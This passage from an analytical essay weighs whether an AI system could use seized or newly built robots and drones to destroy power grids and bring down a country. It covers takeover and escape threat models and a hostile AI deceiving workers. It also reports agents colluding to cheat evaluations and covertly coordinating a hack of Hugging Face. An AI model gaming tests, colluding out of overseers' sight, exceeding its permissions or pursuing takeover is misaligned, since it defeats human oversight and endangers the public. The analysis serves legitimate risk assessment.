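Under the definition, such deaths count only if they result from "an event or series of directly connected events". A famine within months of a blocked harvest seems directly connected, but one that also requires a drought, an export ban and a local war is harder to classify. In either case, other exporters would have time to sell from their stocks and plant more before the next harvest.

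## What changes if an AI system directs the machines

In every real attack described so far, people chose the targets and gave the orders. Some writers on AI safety worry that an AI system could direct robots against its builders' wishes. Such a system could take over existing robots or arrange to have new ones built.

### Taking over existing robots

Nick Bostrom and others have assumed that a superintelligence could invent and build its own weapons. Turchin thinks that a system only somewhat more capable than people might not have time for this, and would instead seize military robots that states had already built. Hackers might do the same. He argues that once a large robot army exists, misusing it takes very little intelligence. His example is a program of a few lines that tells the machines to find a person, kill that person and repeat. The program can be this short only if the machines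 can already find people, reach them and get past defences, which are the difficult parts.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler threat: a computer virus with enough AI to adapt to different machines and trick people into installing it. The danger would depend on how many machines it infected, how powerful they were and how widely they were spread. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden attack on many kinds of machine would be much harder to stop.

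RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. A fleet with identical software would be especially exposed. RAND adds that existing security practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk if owners applied them properly.

Most of the world's robots would be of little use for attacking a power station. The production figures below are estimates from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI.

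| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double | Main limit on use in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Most can do little useful work |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Short battery life |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Usually fixed to a factory floor |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Mostly short range, with no explosives |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

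The number of robots in use is harder to establish. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024. Manufacturers had made only about 21,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2025, assuming that output had been doubling every six months for several years. If drones last two years on average, about 28 million would be in use.

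These machines also depend on people, though there is no reliable overall figure for how much. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator, a large reusable drone, in the air for 24 hours. Some of them steered it or studied its video, which AI might do instead, but others repaired, fuelled and armed it. A Geran makes only one flight, but crews have to fuel it and put it on a launcher, so someone who seized control of its software would still need their help.

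### Building new robots

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI system that secretly prepares tiny factories, which release mosquito-like robots worldwide at the same moment. The scenario would require manufacturing technology that does not exist, and the robots would kill people rather than cut off their electricity. Bostrom adds that such a system could probably devise more effective methods than this one.

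Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Their scenario starts from ordinary factories. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, then robots to replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and eventually machines to assemble products atom by atom. They estimate that once robots did all the work, the number of robots could double about once a year with today's physical technology.

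They also expect this growth to speed up as production improves. The number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If that took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if the number doubled steadily every year.

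In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that the number of robots could double every week, and how natural resources might limit that growth. At that rate, the number would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but uses a different method, based on US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If machines did all the work, the economy could put far more of its output into building more machines. Output would double every 20 months even if half of it went to consumers.

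This assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to it. He also expects a slower start, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

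Critics disagree about whether such estimates are too high or too low. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* thought its estimates too cautious, because a more intelligent system should learn more from each batch of robots than people do. Denain and Rivière are more conservative. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are the precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

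Drones are easier to make, and Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. They do not say how many of these could fly hundreds of kilometres with a heavy warhead.

They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories, so their figures do not refute Binder or Forethought. Output of a single product can double every year, since American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. The claim that hundreds of industries could all double their output in a year is much stronger, and no country has done this.

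Binder argues that if robots could not do one task in every 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. This argument is also weaker for a hostile AI system. People who learned that they were helping to build an army against themselves could refuse, and one missing task might be enough to stop a factory. A hostile system would therefore have to deceive a great many people for years or wait until it no longer needed them.

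### What an AI director could improve

An AI director would help most with coordination, since planning and revising thousands of routes and launch times is largely a computing problem. Maas and colleagues note that the US military used a program to plan its logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA claimed that this program had repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's software agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 1,200 agents had colluded before the hack. This is good evidence that AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers without instructions. But these agents only had to exchange messages and files, which can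 be copied at almost no cost, whereas every drone in a swarm needs its own engine and somebody to fuel and launch it.

An AI director could also replace pilots, which would matter much more for small drones than for a Geran on a stored route. It would make the supply premise easier to meet only if factories were automated too. Until then, even with excellent planning, production would still depend on the availability of parts and workers.

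An AI system could help with only some aspects of penetration. It could analyze the results of one attack and adjust the next much faster than a human staff, which might shorten the six weeks that each side in Ukraine takes to respond to the other. It could not make a battery hold more energy or let a small aircraft carry a large warhead across a continent. Better designs might help over time, but factories would have to build them first.

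An AI system would still need information from control rooms about how heavily loaded the grid was to plan a wider blackout. It could send drones back as soon as crews finished a repair, but Russia's human planners already do this. It could not stop crews from using spare parts stored in a warehouse or families from eating the food they have at home.

An AI system might make social failure more likely by spreading false reports during a blackout. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Elon Musk's fear that AI could use fake news to start wars. There is no good evidence that such reports could turn rationing into collapse, and Ukraine's government has survived years of blackouts and Russian propaganda.

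If each premise has a probability of 0.7, as in the earlier arithmetic, the whole chain has a probability of about 12 per cent. If an AI system made coordination certain, that would rise to 17 per cent, and if it also made supply certain, the figure would be 24 per cent. Even if penetration were certain too, the probability would be only 34 per cent, because the damage would still have to spread, outlast repair and bring down society.

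### The AI system's own power supply

An AI system runs in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. If its robots destroyed the grid that supplied these data centres, it would shut itself down, so a system that needed to keep running would have a strong reason to protect the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger list turning off the electricity among the ways people might try to stop an escaped AI system.

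This objection matters less if the data centre is in another country, because blacking out one country would not affect computers in the other unless the two countries shared a grid or depended on the same supplies. The objection is much stronger against a scenario of worldwide attack.

Many data centres also have their own diesel generators, but a centre using 100 megawatts would burn about 600,000 litres of fuel a day. That is roughly 20 road tankers, and deliveries could stop in a national collapse. A solar or nuclear plant on the site could run for longer, but it would also need maintenance. The computers would need maintenance too, and replacing their chips requires factories and suppliers in several countries.

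Another reply is that the system might not act to preserve itself. Someone could program it to do as much damage as possible, or it might pursue a goal without accounting for its power supply. The objection would then not rule out a single attack, since drones already in the air could carry on without the system. But a system that blacked itself out on the first night could not direct another attack a week later, and crews could repair the damage in the meantime. Under this assumption, a sudden blackout is therefore more plausible than a shortage lasting months.

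A human ally could solve more of these problems. A friendly state could guard the data centre, deliver its fuel and launch the drones. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI system working with its owners would have an advantage over one in hiding, because it would not have to use resources to hide or to fight them. They also suggest a system might force some people to work for it until machines could replace them. But if a state is its willing ally, the scenario looks much like an ordinary war in which one side has a very good planning tool.

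### Other means of attack

An AI system that set out to harm people might not choose robots at all. Turchin accepts that military robots may pose little global risk if other weapons outperform them. Maas and colleagues point out that states already have many weapons that are at least as destructive, and suggest armed forces might see swarms as an addition to these weapons rather than a replacement.

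RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, but not robot swarms. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction by any of these three means, though not impossible in every case.

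The team found that an AI system could cause extinction only if it acquired that aim, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could carry on without human support. Vermeer says someone might plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

National collapse would be much easier to cause than human extinction, and the team deliberately left societal collapse out of its study. The study therefore doesn't show that a robot attack on infrastructure would fail. An AI system might not need to outlast humanity to help bring down one country, especially with an ally. But it would still need control of physical machines, and probably people to maintain and launch them. Two of the study's four requirements apply to such an attack almost unchanged.

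The closest alternative to a robot swarm for attacking infrastructure is a cyberattack. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that power generation, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers, so an AI system might be able to disrupt them without drones. But crews could often restart equipment that a cyberattack had only switched off, so robots that destroyed equipment might still add to the harm.

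Better alternatives make an AI system less likely to choose robots, but they don't change how well robots would work. The system might also lack access to those alternatives or the time to prepare them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a newly escaped system to use relatively simple means because it would be under pressure from its owners and from rival AI systems.

### AI in defence, grid operation and repair

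Defenders can use AI too, and they have long used automated weapons. According to Maas and colleagues, dozens of countries protect their warships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an operator. On land, software that recognises images and sounds can help crews tell drones from birds, and interceptor drones that steer themselves need fewer pilots.

This could matter most in a very large attack. In the earlier example, a defence that could engage only 500 of 1,000 drones let 560 through. If software allowed it to engage 800 with the same success rate, 296 would get through. The defenders would still need enough interceptors, and mistakes would be dangerous near an airport.

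An AI system could also help grid operators forecast demand, test the likely effects of a failure and decide which customers to disconnect. Some of the most useful improvements don't need AI. In the Iberian blackout, Spanish staff ran out of time to connect shunt reactors by hand, and ordinary automatic switches could have connected them.

Giving software control of the grid also creates new dangers. The software could repeat one mistake at hundreds of sites, or an intruder could use it to attack the grid. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an extreme case in which a single AI system runs the world's infrastructure and then stops working, which stops everything it controls. Operators can reduce the danger by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them.

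Automated factories could also help the country under attack, since robots able to build other robots could presumably make transformers and rebuild substations. In the repair model, if automation let the attacker do four times as much damage each week but also let the country repair it four times as fast, the amount of unrepaired damage would settle at the same level as before.

The danger would be much greater if only the attacker had automated. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. If all of that production went into attacks and caused four times as much damage, and the victim's repair rate stayed the same, its unrepaired damage would level off at four times the previous level.
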